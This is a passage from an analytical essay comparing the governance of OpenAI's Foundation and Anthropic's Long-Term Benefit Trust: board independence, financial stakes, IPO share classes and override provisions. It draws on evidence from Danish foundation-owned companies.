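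That vote would be hard to win if the Foundation opposed it. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against, the other side needs 90% of the remaining shares to reach 66.7% of the total, which it could not do without Microsoft. The Foundation will lose some of this protection if it sells shares or the Group issues many new ones.

Under California's terms, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. In the hospital example, they would have to ignore the $200 million cost of a delay, which directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh against the danger. Not For Private Gain called this requirement critical but regretted that it does not clearly extend to other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

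The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the Group to reduce a risk or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board when OpenAI (2024) announced it that May. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four members, so he was helping to review his own launches. He was still a member when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who now chairs the committee, joined later that year. The memorandum bars the chair from sitting on the Group's board but lets him attend all its meetings and see the same information as its directors.

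The committee's exact powers depend partly on a September 2024 board resolution, which Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to publish. The campaign also argues that part-time directors cannot supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts.

A majority of the Group's directors must be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. A large shareholding could count as such an interest, but the Group's board decides whether it does. Only independent directors may sit on the audit, pay and nominations committees. California's terms include neither of the 2019 rules. They don't limit how many directors may hold shares, and they don't reserve any votes for directors who hold none.

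California's attorney general can at least monitor the Foundation. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights, and it must pay the reasonable cost of outside experts who review such a deal. Its directors must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior executives every quarter. These terms help with the staff shortage that makes most charities hard to supervise. But the notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, and an attorney general who objected to a deal might still have to go to court.

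### Two boards with almost the same members

When the recapitalisation closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success together. The overlap has a practical advantage, because a separate Foundation board might learn about the business only from management's summaries.

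But directors who sit on both boards have to supervise themselves. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now also serve on the Group's board. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, replacing the Group's directors takes six votes. Even if both Foundation-only directors were in favour, they would need the votes of four colleagues who sit on the Group's board.

The memorandum requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards, to remind them that they owe their duties to the mission. Not For Private Gain questions whether even conscientious directors can always keep the two roles apart. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit board's attempt to impose its will in November 2023 is a partial counterexample,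 though it failed within days.

Both attorneys general wanted the Foundation to have, by 28 October 2026, a second director who served only on its board. On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, who until 2021 led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, announced that he was joining the Foundation's board. The Foundation gave him a seat on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the Group's board.

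This met the deadline under Delaware's wording but may not have under California's. Delaware asked that at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, not serve on the PBC's board, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Kolter and Christiano satisfy that. California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. If "current" refers to October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the older directors had to give up a seat on the Group's board.

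OpenAI's account fits the stricter reading. OpenAI says a second Foundation director will "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, and it still described this as a future step after adding Christiano to its list of directors. The Foundation now has a second director who serves only on its board, but it is unclear whether the Foundation has kept the promise as California wrote it.

Christiano's appointment is some evidence that a self-selecting board can choose a critic. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 15% over the next three years. He also asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify. Neither he nor the Foundation said whether he kept any equity from his years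 at the company.

Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models. This protects the government's work from his conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with the subject he knows best.

### A stake that belongs to the Foundation

If none of the Foundation's directors owned shares in the Group, each would be financially disinterested, but the Foundation would still have an institutional stake, an economic interest that belongs to the institution and not to its members. Its 26% holding was worth about $130 billion when the recapitalisation closed. At that valuation, if a delay cut the Group's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion, while the directors would lose nothing. CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders* reports that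 in March 2026 the Foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, a minimum smaller than that loss.

An institutional stake is in some ways harder to guard against than a personal one. A director who votes for a launch to protect her own fortune knows that she should not, but if she votes for it so that the Foundation can pay for Alzheimer's research, she may think she is serving the mission. Recusal cannot help, because the interest comes with the seat, so every director has it.

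The duty to consider only the mission on safety issues does not fully solve this problem. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the duty bars the Group's directors from weighing its financial interests for their own sake. But a director could argue that larger grants are part of the mission, and so consider the money anyway.

The nonprofit also had an institutional stake before 2025. Press reports put its share of the old company at about 2%, and it was entitled to all profits above the investors' caps, which mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. On the 2% share alone, a $10 billion fall in the company's value would have cost the nonprofit about $200 million, compared with $2.6 billion at 26%.

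The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The Foundation gets more shares the further the price exceeds that level, but OpenAI has not published how many shares it would receive.

When the share price changes, a warrant's value changes by a much larger percentage than that of ordinary shares. Suppose the price is heading for twelve times its starting level, and a decision would reduce that to eleven. Ordinary shares would lose about 8% of their value. The warrant pays only for the part above ten, so its payout would fall by half, from two to one. If the price were heading for nine times its starting level, the warrant would pay nothing. The Foundation would then have a reason to gamble, because a success could produce a payout and a failure would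 leave it at zero.

Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed where the public needs caution, and that this could bias the safety committee. The concern is reasonable, but its force depends on when a delay occurs. OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years. A three-month delay in 2027 would hardly affect the warrant's value if the company had caught up by 2040, but a delay in the last year could cost the Foundation a great deal.

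The company argues that the stake gives the mission more money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before OpenAI builds human-level AI. OpenAI had earlier said that the nonprofit's resources would grow as the PBC grew. A poor foundation could do little for the public, and if the Foundation had no shares, all the gains would go to private owners.

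Many charities were not reassured, and more than 60 organisations joined a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Foundation's close ties to the company alarmed its critics most. The company's argument is a reason for the Foundation to be rich, but not for its wealth to consist of shares in the company it supervises. Other foundations that own companies, such as the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, have a similar interest in their companies' success.

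The Foundation could reduce the problem by selling many of its ordinary shares and investing the money elsewhere. It would keep its right to appoint the Group's directors, because that right comes from the Class N stock, but protecting those directors would be harder. If its share of the votes fell from 26% to 10%, 74% of the other shares could outvote it, instead of the 90% needed now. It would also miss any later rise in the price of the shares it sold, and the warrant would still give it a financial interest in the company.

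### The board before a stock-market listing

In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected the appointments to a possible listing in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reported that the listing could come as early as 2026 and that Vince would chair the audit committee. Both men have experience running large regulated companies, which a company needs when it prepares to go public.

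They also run businesses that could have dealings with OpenAI. A bank might buy OpenAI's software, lend to its suppliers or earn fees from its investors. Taylor also has an outside interest as a co-founder of Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service. Not For Private Gain criticises OpenAI for counting some directors as independent despite such ties. Recusal would not work well for a director whose company depends on OpenAI's models every day.

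A listing could also change what directors own. The 2016 bylaws allow a reasonable fee for serving on the nonprofit's board, and California's terms do not cap directors' pay or forbid the Group to pay them in shares. Listed American companies often pay outside directors partly in shares. If the Group did so, eight of the Foundation's eleven directors would acquire a stake through their seats on the Group's board. The 2019 rule would have allowed at most five to hold one. OpenAI would have to publish what its directors earn and how many shares they own before a listing.

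Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive now takes two-thirds of the Group's directors who are not employees. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The change became public through court documents from Elon Musk's expert witness, the Columbia law professor David Schizer, as Shopifreaks reported in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, had sued OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and the case went to trial in 2026.

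The Group's board has eight such directors, so six must agree to dismiss Altman, and three can keep him in office. The new rule would not have prevented his dismissal in 2023, because all three directors who were not employees voted against him. Six of the Foundation's eleven directors could also get around the rule by replacing the Group's board with people willing to dismiss him. If the staff again threatened to leave, they would need a better answer than the directors had in 2023.

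## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company the following year. OpenAI's nonprofit directors managed its company themselves until 2025, but Anthropic has an ordinary board of directors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the right to elect most of that board. The trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors. Anthropic calls the trust an experiment, and said when announcing the design in 2023 that it was not yet ready to present the trust as an example for others.

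### How the trust works

Anthropic's investment documents from 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, the company asked lawyers and scholars to look for weaknesses in the plan. When it completed its Series C fundraising round in 2023, it replaced the committee with a trust and gave the trustees a special kind of share, Class T stock. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers, explain that this stock let the trustees elect one of five directors at first. The number would rise to two and then three over time or as the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect a majority within four years.

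The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its purpose is the same as Anthropic's. The trustees must make sure that the company responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its public benefit, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Because this duty does not put safety first, in the example of the model that could help criminals attack hospitals, Anthropic's trustees would have to give some weight to the $200 million cost of a delay, which OpenAI's directors must ignore.

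The trustees gain nothing from the Class T stock. Morley and colleagues described its financial claim in 2023 as very small, and under the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 it has no economic rights at all. The trust therefore lacks the institutional stake that complicates the OpenAI Foundation's position. Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a fund for charitable gifts, but the fund is separate from the trust (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who favours a delay therefore does not have to worry that it will reduce a charitable budget she controls.

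In Anthropic's 2023 announcement, the rule against financial stakes applies only to the trustees, not to the directors they elect. According to the announcement, companies often pay directors in shares, so the directors who vote on the hospital problem could have a stake in the launch even though the trustees who chose them have none.

The trustees have no vote on a launch. If they heard about a problem with a model a month beforehand, they could advise the board to wait. If the board refused, they could replace the directors they had elected, but the new directors would need time to study the test results, and by then the model might be on sale. The power to replace directors is better suited to changing who makes many decisions than to stopping a single one. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy, and the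 October prospectus denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, claims that the trust can stop company decisions, but it can probably do so only through its directors.

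The trustees can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quoted a company spokesperson on this point two weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. But directors elect and dismiss chief executives, so a board with a majority chosen by the trust could do it. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic about the design, said she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic.

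On paper, the trustees have good access to information. An agreement with the company lets them ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, presumably including raw test results and money for outside testers. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable effort. An executive who wanted to play down the hospital problem might use the confidentiality exception, since hospitals could be customers.

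The company must also warn the trustees before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of Anthropic's charter as of September 2026.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

The published criteria for trustees are loose. For the first appointments, Anthropic's board looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks, benefits and likely course. Outsiders can't check these qualities as they can check share ownership. Even the ban on a financial stake is vague, because the 2023 announcement does not define such a stake. It leaves open whether a trustee may keep an index fund that buys Anthropic's shares or have a spouse who works for the company.

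The announcement also omits the trustees' pay and the grounds on which a trustee could lose her seat before her one-year term ends, both of which affect her independence.

The trust agreement lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of it for long enough, take the trustees to court. Morley and colleagues don't give the percentage or the period. The trust is supposed to check the same people who can sue. They have a reason to sue trustees who obstruct profitable launches, but little reason to sue trustees who approve everything. Nobody with the right to sue represents the public, whereas the attorneys general of California and Delaware do so for OpenAI's Foundation.

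Stockholders can separately sue Anthropic's directors over how they balance profit and the mission. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that investors can combine their holdings to reach the minimum needed to sue, which for a listed company is at most $2 million of stock. At Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share, that is about 24,100 shares, so many pension funds could qualify alone. But the law does not require an independent audit of whether a PBC serves its mission, so an investor who sues would have to find the evidence elsewhere.

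The trust agreement would resolve many of these questions, but it was still private on 7 October 2026, as loops complained. So was a "voting agreement" to which the trust appears to be a party, and which might restrict how the trustees choose directors. The author hoped that the stock-market listing would make both documents public. It is unclear whether Anthropic filed either of them, or disclosed the trustees' pay, as part of the offering.

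### From the first five trustees to Bernanke and Stubbs

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new members by majority vote, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

| Trustee | Background | Chosen by | Still a trustee in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Anthropic's board | Yes |
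| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | Anthropic's board | No |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a charity | Anthropic's board | No |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Anthropic's board | No |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | Anthropic's board | No |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Trustees | Yes |
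| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's Supreme Court | Trustees | No |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Trustees | Yes |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Trustees | Yes |

Anthropic described the trustees' expertise in much the same way in its 2023 announcement and its October 2026 prospectus, both of which list AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Of the first five trustees, only Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, did technical research on AI safety for a living. None of the four trustees in late October had made a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

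The trustees could defend these choices. Their main job is to pick directors, and Anthropic pointed out that Bernanke had led the US central bank through the 2008 financial crisis. Someone who has run an institution that often has to make unpopular decisions may be good at spotting directors who can do the same. Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised him for following the evidence when it contradicted the accepted view. That habit is useful when a trustee has to read bad test results. But a body with nobody from the field has to rely more on management or hired experts to explain what those results mean.

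The loose criteria allowed this change. They list four fields of expertise for the trust as a whole but don't reserve a seat for any of them, and under the prospectus the trust is only "intended" to have this expertise. If the rules had reserved a seat for an AI safety specialist, the trustees would have had to find one when Christiano's seat became free. The trustees may still choose one, because a fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

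The later appointments are also some evidence against the fear that members of self-selecting bodies only recruit people like themselves. TheWrap found that at least two of the first trustees had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Their successors come from central banking, the courts and astrophysics. But it is hard to know how far the trustees made these choices themselves. Anthropic says the trustees select new members "in consultation with Anthropic", so executives may have suggested or discouraged particular candidates.

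Cuéllar's move from the trust to Anthropic raises a different problem, which is that the prospect of a job at the company could influence a trustee's decisions. He became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. During those seven months the trust elected a director and appointed Bernanke. None of this shows that the prospect of a job influenced him. But if the trust has a rule about later employment, it didn't prevent him from moving straight into an executive post, and the remaining trustees now know that such a move is possible. A two-year ban on such moves would have kept him out of the job until 2028.

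### Why one-year terms?

Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues explain that the short term makes the trustees re-evaluate one another frequently. A trustee who stops reading the papers can leave at the end of the year without her colleagues having to accuse her of anything. Well-known people may also be more willing to accept a seat for only a year, though Morley and colleagues don't make this argument.

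The main objection is that a majority can use the yearly vote to drop dissenters. The trust's empty seats make this easier. Between August and October 2026 it had only three trustees, so two could appoint a new colleague and, if renewals follow the same rule, refuse to renew the third. A trustee who wanted the board to delay a launch in September would have had to consider whether the other two might refuse to renew her.

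The duty to consult the company could make this worse. If giving a trustee another term counts as an appointment, the other trustees have to ask the chief executive every year what he thinks of someone whose job is to check him. They don't have to follow his advice, but the trustee will know he was asked.

One-year terms don't prevent entrenchment either, because trustees can serve any number of them. Shah has been a trustee since the beginning. But the other four of the first five seats changed hands within about three years, and rapid turnover makes trustees more likely to drift from the founders' reading of the mission.

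### A majority with an empty seat

Directors appointed by the trust became a majority of Anthropic's board in the spring of 2026, more than a year before the deadline. Anthropic announced this on 14 April, along with the appointment to the board of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust had really elected a majority.

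The majority lasted a few weeks. Jay Kreps, a software executive who held one of the trust's four seats, resigned in May, and loops guesses that he had a conflict of interest. That left three directors whom the trust had elected: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

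Under the charter of the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay the hospital model while the other three wanted to launch it, Dario Amodei would have decided. For more than four months, until at least early October, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board even if they had all voted together.

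The prospectus describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, which remains true when a seat is empty. Anthropic may have needed time to find someone suitable while it prepared for the listing, and the trust itself was short of members. But the rules could have preserved the trust's majority during the delay, for example by letting the trustees name a temporary director or by giving one of the trust's directors the tie-breaking vote until the trustees filled the seat.

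Outsiders also had trouble working out who belonged to the trust's majority. The announcement of Liddell's appointment didn't mention the trust, so loops inferred by elimination that it had elected him.

### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares had begun trading by 19 November, when The Irish Times published *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), and the offering closed on 20 November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author, reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private share sale.

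In the listing, the founders received a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally and has no claim on profits. The ordinary Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%, and selling more of them doesn't dilute the founders' majority. Shareholders elect three of the seven directors by this general vote, and the trust elects the other four.

The founders hold this share through Founder LLC. Each founder who is still at Anthropic has one vote in it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the majority decides. Any four of the seven can therefore direct the 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

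Anthropic justified this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported in September. The argument for the trust assumes nearly the opposite, that good stewards should have no money at stake. At the end of September each founder held between 241 and 245 million Class A shares, including certain options. At $83 a share, that is about $20 billion each, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. If a delayed launch cut the share price by 1%, each founder would lose about $200 million. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but 20% of that loss would still be about $40 million.

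HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove one of the four directors it selects. Zinner's account of the final prospectus also mentions an extra approval for one seat. HeadTopics expects the founders to control the committee, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, confirms only that Daniela Amodei sits on it.

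She can do so because Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company" from its usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board. The trust's own power therefore allows an executive with about $20 billion in shares to help decide who fills one of the trust's seats.

Requiring the committee's consent may be justified. It makes the seventh director someone both sides accept, and it stops a reckless group of trustees from taking over the company by themselves. But it leaves the trust with only three directors it can choose freely, which is not a majority on a board of seven. If the committee refused every candidate, the board could return to last summer's three-against-three position. The chief executive would again have the deciding vote if the new charter kept the old rule on ties.

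The balance of power will change when most of the founders have gone and the Class F share disappears. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms, which companies have often done to slow hostile takeovers. This could also slow the trustees in changing the board, unless they can still remove their directors between elections.

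Outside investors have few votes under these rules. Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, before counting extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. They and the seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of shares in the private sale hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. Some of them have other means of influence. Google has agreed to provide up to another $10 billion if Anthropic meets certain conditions, and the chipmaker AMD has promised up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic receives and installs its products. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September. A supplier who disliked a delay could make financing harder without having a vote. Zinner adds that the contracts are not evidence that any supplier has done this.

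### Who can override the trust

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions a "failsafe". The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not give its size.

Morley and colleagues describe two other ways to change the trust. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the company's directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. After that, the trustees would have been negotiating largely with people they had chosen.

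Critics regard the failsafe as a serious weakness. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but argued that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. This seems to conflict with the September 2026 charter, in which loops found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Turning the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock.

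These claims are compatible if the failsafe is in the trust agreement instead of the charter, as loops suspects. A company's charter has to be public but a trust agreement doesn't, so the lack of an override in the charter is little evidence about whether the trust agreement has one. It is still unclear how this fits with what Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023, that the charter and the trust agreement used the same procedures for changes. Anthropic may have altered the charter since then.

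The listing has made it harder to tell whether the trust can be overruled. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders can overrule it if the employees join them. The prospectus provides for a special Class E stock for employees other than the founders, which has no economic rights but carries votes on "certain limited matters". Changes to the trust could be among those matters, which would explain his claim. He and loops read different documents, so he could be right about the listed company even though the September charter contained no such power.

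The failsafe's effect also depends on which votes count towards its threshold. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the threshold is 75%. If it is a share of the votes on general matters, nobody can reach it without the founders, and the founders need only about half of the Class A votes to reach it. The founders would then be the trust's main protection against investors. If every share with a claim on profits counts instead, the Class F share is irrelevant, and Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, could together use their 28% to block any change, including one the founders wanted.

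Some way of overriding the trust is defensible. Without one, there might be nobody who could correct a terrible mistake by the trustees, since they choose one another and have no money at stake. Anthropic argued that it should be possible to repair an untested design. It has also planned for the loss of the Class T stock. If the stock passed to someone with no duty to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit, according to The Standard.

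But if Mowshowitz is right, the override belongs to people the trust is supposed to check. OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to resign, and many of them had shares to sell. Anthropic's employees would not have to threaten to resign, because they could vote with the founders to overrule the trustees. Even without a vote, trustees who expected to lose one might decide not to replace a director over a launch that most of the staff wanted.

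## Evidence from companies owned by foundations

OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements are too new to show how such bodies behave over decades, but northern Europe has much older examples. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since 1882, and another foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Board members at such foundations usually earn a fixed fee, seldom if ever own part of the company, and often choose their own successors. On average, companies under such boards have not done badly, although standard economic theory predicts that they will.

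### How an industrial foundation works

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls an ordinary company. Usually the company's founder gives it the shares late in life, instead of selling them or leaving them to heirs. In Denmark the gift is irrevocable, and nobody owns the foundation. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 such foundations, about 400 of them economically significant. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. Industrial foundations are rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's votes.

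The founder's charter usually puts the company's survival first and gifts to charity second. The Hempel Foundation, for example, must first secure the future of the Hempel companies on a sound business basis, and may then give away profits. Such a mission is much easier to guard than an AI developer's, because what is good for the business is usually good for the mission.

Danish law limits what board members can gain. Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen (2024), in *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024*, explain that a foundation needs at least three board members, and that the founder and the founder's family may not hold a majority. A member must stay out of any decision about a contract between herself and the foundation, and out of dealings with other people if she has a significant interest that conflicts with the foundation's. These rules do not forbid her to own shares in the company,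 so board members' lack of such holdings seems to be mostly a matter of custom.

Members' pay must be reasonable for the work involved, and the state can recover any excess. A national code, reproduced by the Danish foundation Bygningsfonden Den Blå Planet, recommends a fixed fee. Foundations must follow the code or explain why they do not, according to Lauritzen Fonden's *Statutory report on foundation governance* (2024). In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, 10% of members earned nothing, and the average was a little over $13,000 a year, about a third of what directors of listed companies earned. Hawaii's Bishop Estate once paid its trustees more than 50 times that average.

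The Danish Business Authority (Erhvervsstyrelsen) supervises these foundations. It can remove some or all of a board's members, according to *Erhvervsdrivende fonde*, a summary by the accountancy firm BDO. Every foundation must publish audited accounts that disclose its managers' pay and its dealings with related parties. In one case, a foundation had paid at least 68,000 kroner of a person's rent and lent them 85,000 kroner, although loans to members of the management are illegal. The authority ordered the foundation to reclaim 391,000 kroner in all, about $60,000, plus interest (Erhvervsstyrelsen, 2017).

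A board also needs the authority's approval to change the foundation's purpose. On the prevailing legal view, the board must show that the old purpose has become impossible or seriously inappropriate. This protects well against a formal change of mission, but not against mission drift.

The authority does not judge business decisions. Hansmann and Thomsen call its supervision light because it can replace board members only for gross violations, which do not include running a company badly. Private parties generally cannot sue over mismanagement either. Outsiders therefore have little power to discipline a board that is lazy but keeps honest accounts.

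### Survival, debt and management turnover

In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that a foundation-owned firm had a 30% chance of surviving past the age of 40, against 10% for other firms.

Part of this gap arises because founders often create foundations about 30 years after starting the company. Suppose 1,000 firms start with equal prospects and 600 fail before they are 30. Most of the 600 would have failed before they could become foundation-owned, so their failures would lower the survival rate of the other firms. Foundation-owned firms would then appear to live longer even if foundations made no difference.

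Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared only firms that had reached the age of 30. Of these, 30% of the foundation-owned firms had disappeared by the age of 60, compared with 80% of the others. This comparison leaves out early failures, but founders may still have chosen foundations for their strongest companies.

The study also counts a company as having disappeared if a buyer absorbs it. Many foundations' charters require them to keep a majority stake in the company, so their companies are much less likely to disappear this way. A long life may therefore mean that a company is well run, or only that its owner is not allowed to sell it. Foundation-owned firms were not significantly less likely to disappear in a given year than family firms of similar size and profitability.

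Foundation-owned firms borrowed less than others. Equity, the share of a company's assets financed by its owners, averaged 52% in foundation-owned firms and 42% in others. After allowing for size, profits and industry, the gap was 11 percentage points, or 6 compared with family firms. Low debt helps a company survive a bad year, but a foundation that refuses to dilute its ownership may struggle to raise money, which would be a serious handicap for an AI developer.

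The findings on management turnover are the most relevant to the fear that self-selecting boards protect bad executives. After a profitable year, foundation-owned firms lost about 0.07 fewer managers a year than similar firms. After a loss-making year, that difference disappeared, and they lost slightly more managers than family firms did. The data do not distinguish dismissals from voluntary departures, but this pattern would be unlikely if boards never reacted to failure.

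### Are they as profitable as other companies?

Hansmann and Thomsen review several studies of listed Danish companies between 1982 and 2008, which found that foundation-owned firms earned about the same return on equity as others and had steadier profits. Thomsen's lecture slides, *Foundations Owning Firms*, list a 2002 study that found they performed well in Germany too. He has since studied 318 listed firms between 2000 and 2020. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a report of his talk by the business school Sasin, says that foundation-owned firms were more profitable than the family-owned and investor-owned firms he compared them with.

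This result counts against the argument that board members need a financial stake to work hard. Career ambition does not explain it either, because the average member of a Danish foundation's board was 64, nearly ten years older than the average director of an investor-owned company.

But a high rate of return can come from a shortage of money. Suppose a foundation-owned firm can afford only one project, which costs $100 million and earns 15% a year. An investor-owned rival invests in the same project and in a second that costs the same but earns 8%. The rival's average return is only 11.5%, but it makes $23 million a year while the foundation-owned firm makes $15 million. If capital costs 6%, both projects are worth investing in.

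Selection also affects both sides of the comparison. Foreign buyers often take over the most profitable investor-owned Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and the data, making foundation-owned firms look better than they are. Founders also presumably gave foundations companies that were already doing well. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that this early success could last, since half of the companies in their sample had been under foundations for more than 50 years. Their argument is persuasive for those companies, but the sample could not include foundation-owned firms that failed before the study began.

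Denmark's savings banks are a useful comparison because no successful founder chose foundation ownership for them. A 1988 law let cooperative savings associations become companies controlled by foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only 6 survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor supervision by the foundations' boards.

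Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that board members work harder when they see themselves as heirs to a famous founder, and the banks had no such founder. A simpler explanation is that the banks were mediocre before they converted. Until 2011, Danish law also required most of each foundation's board to sit on the bank's board, so board members were largely supervising themselves.

### Managerial distance

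Henry Hansmann, who proposed the contract-failure theory of nonprofits, and Steen Thomsen wanted to know why some foundation-owned companies did better than others. They studied 110 of them over the years 2003 to 2008. They measured how far each foundation's board stood apart from the company, which an earlier version of the work, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, called managerial distance. A company scored one point for each of these features:

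- At most two members of the foundation's board also sit on the company's board.
- Outside investors hold some of the company's shares privately.
- Outside investors hold shares that trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter supports charity in general.

The second and third features exclude each other, so the highest possible score was five. The average return on assets was 5%. After controlling for size, age, industry and year, each extra point in the score was associated with a return 1.1 percentage points higher, or $11 million a year for a company with $1 billion in assets.

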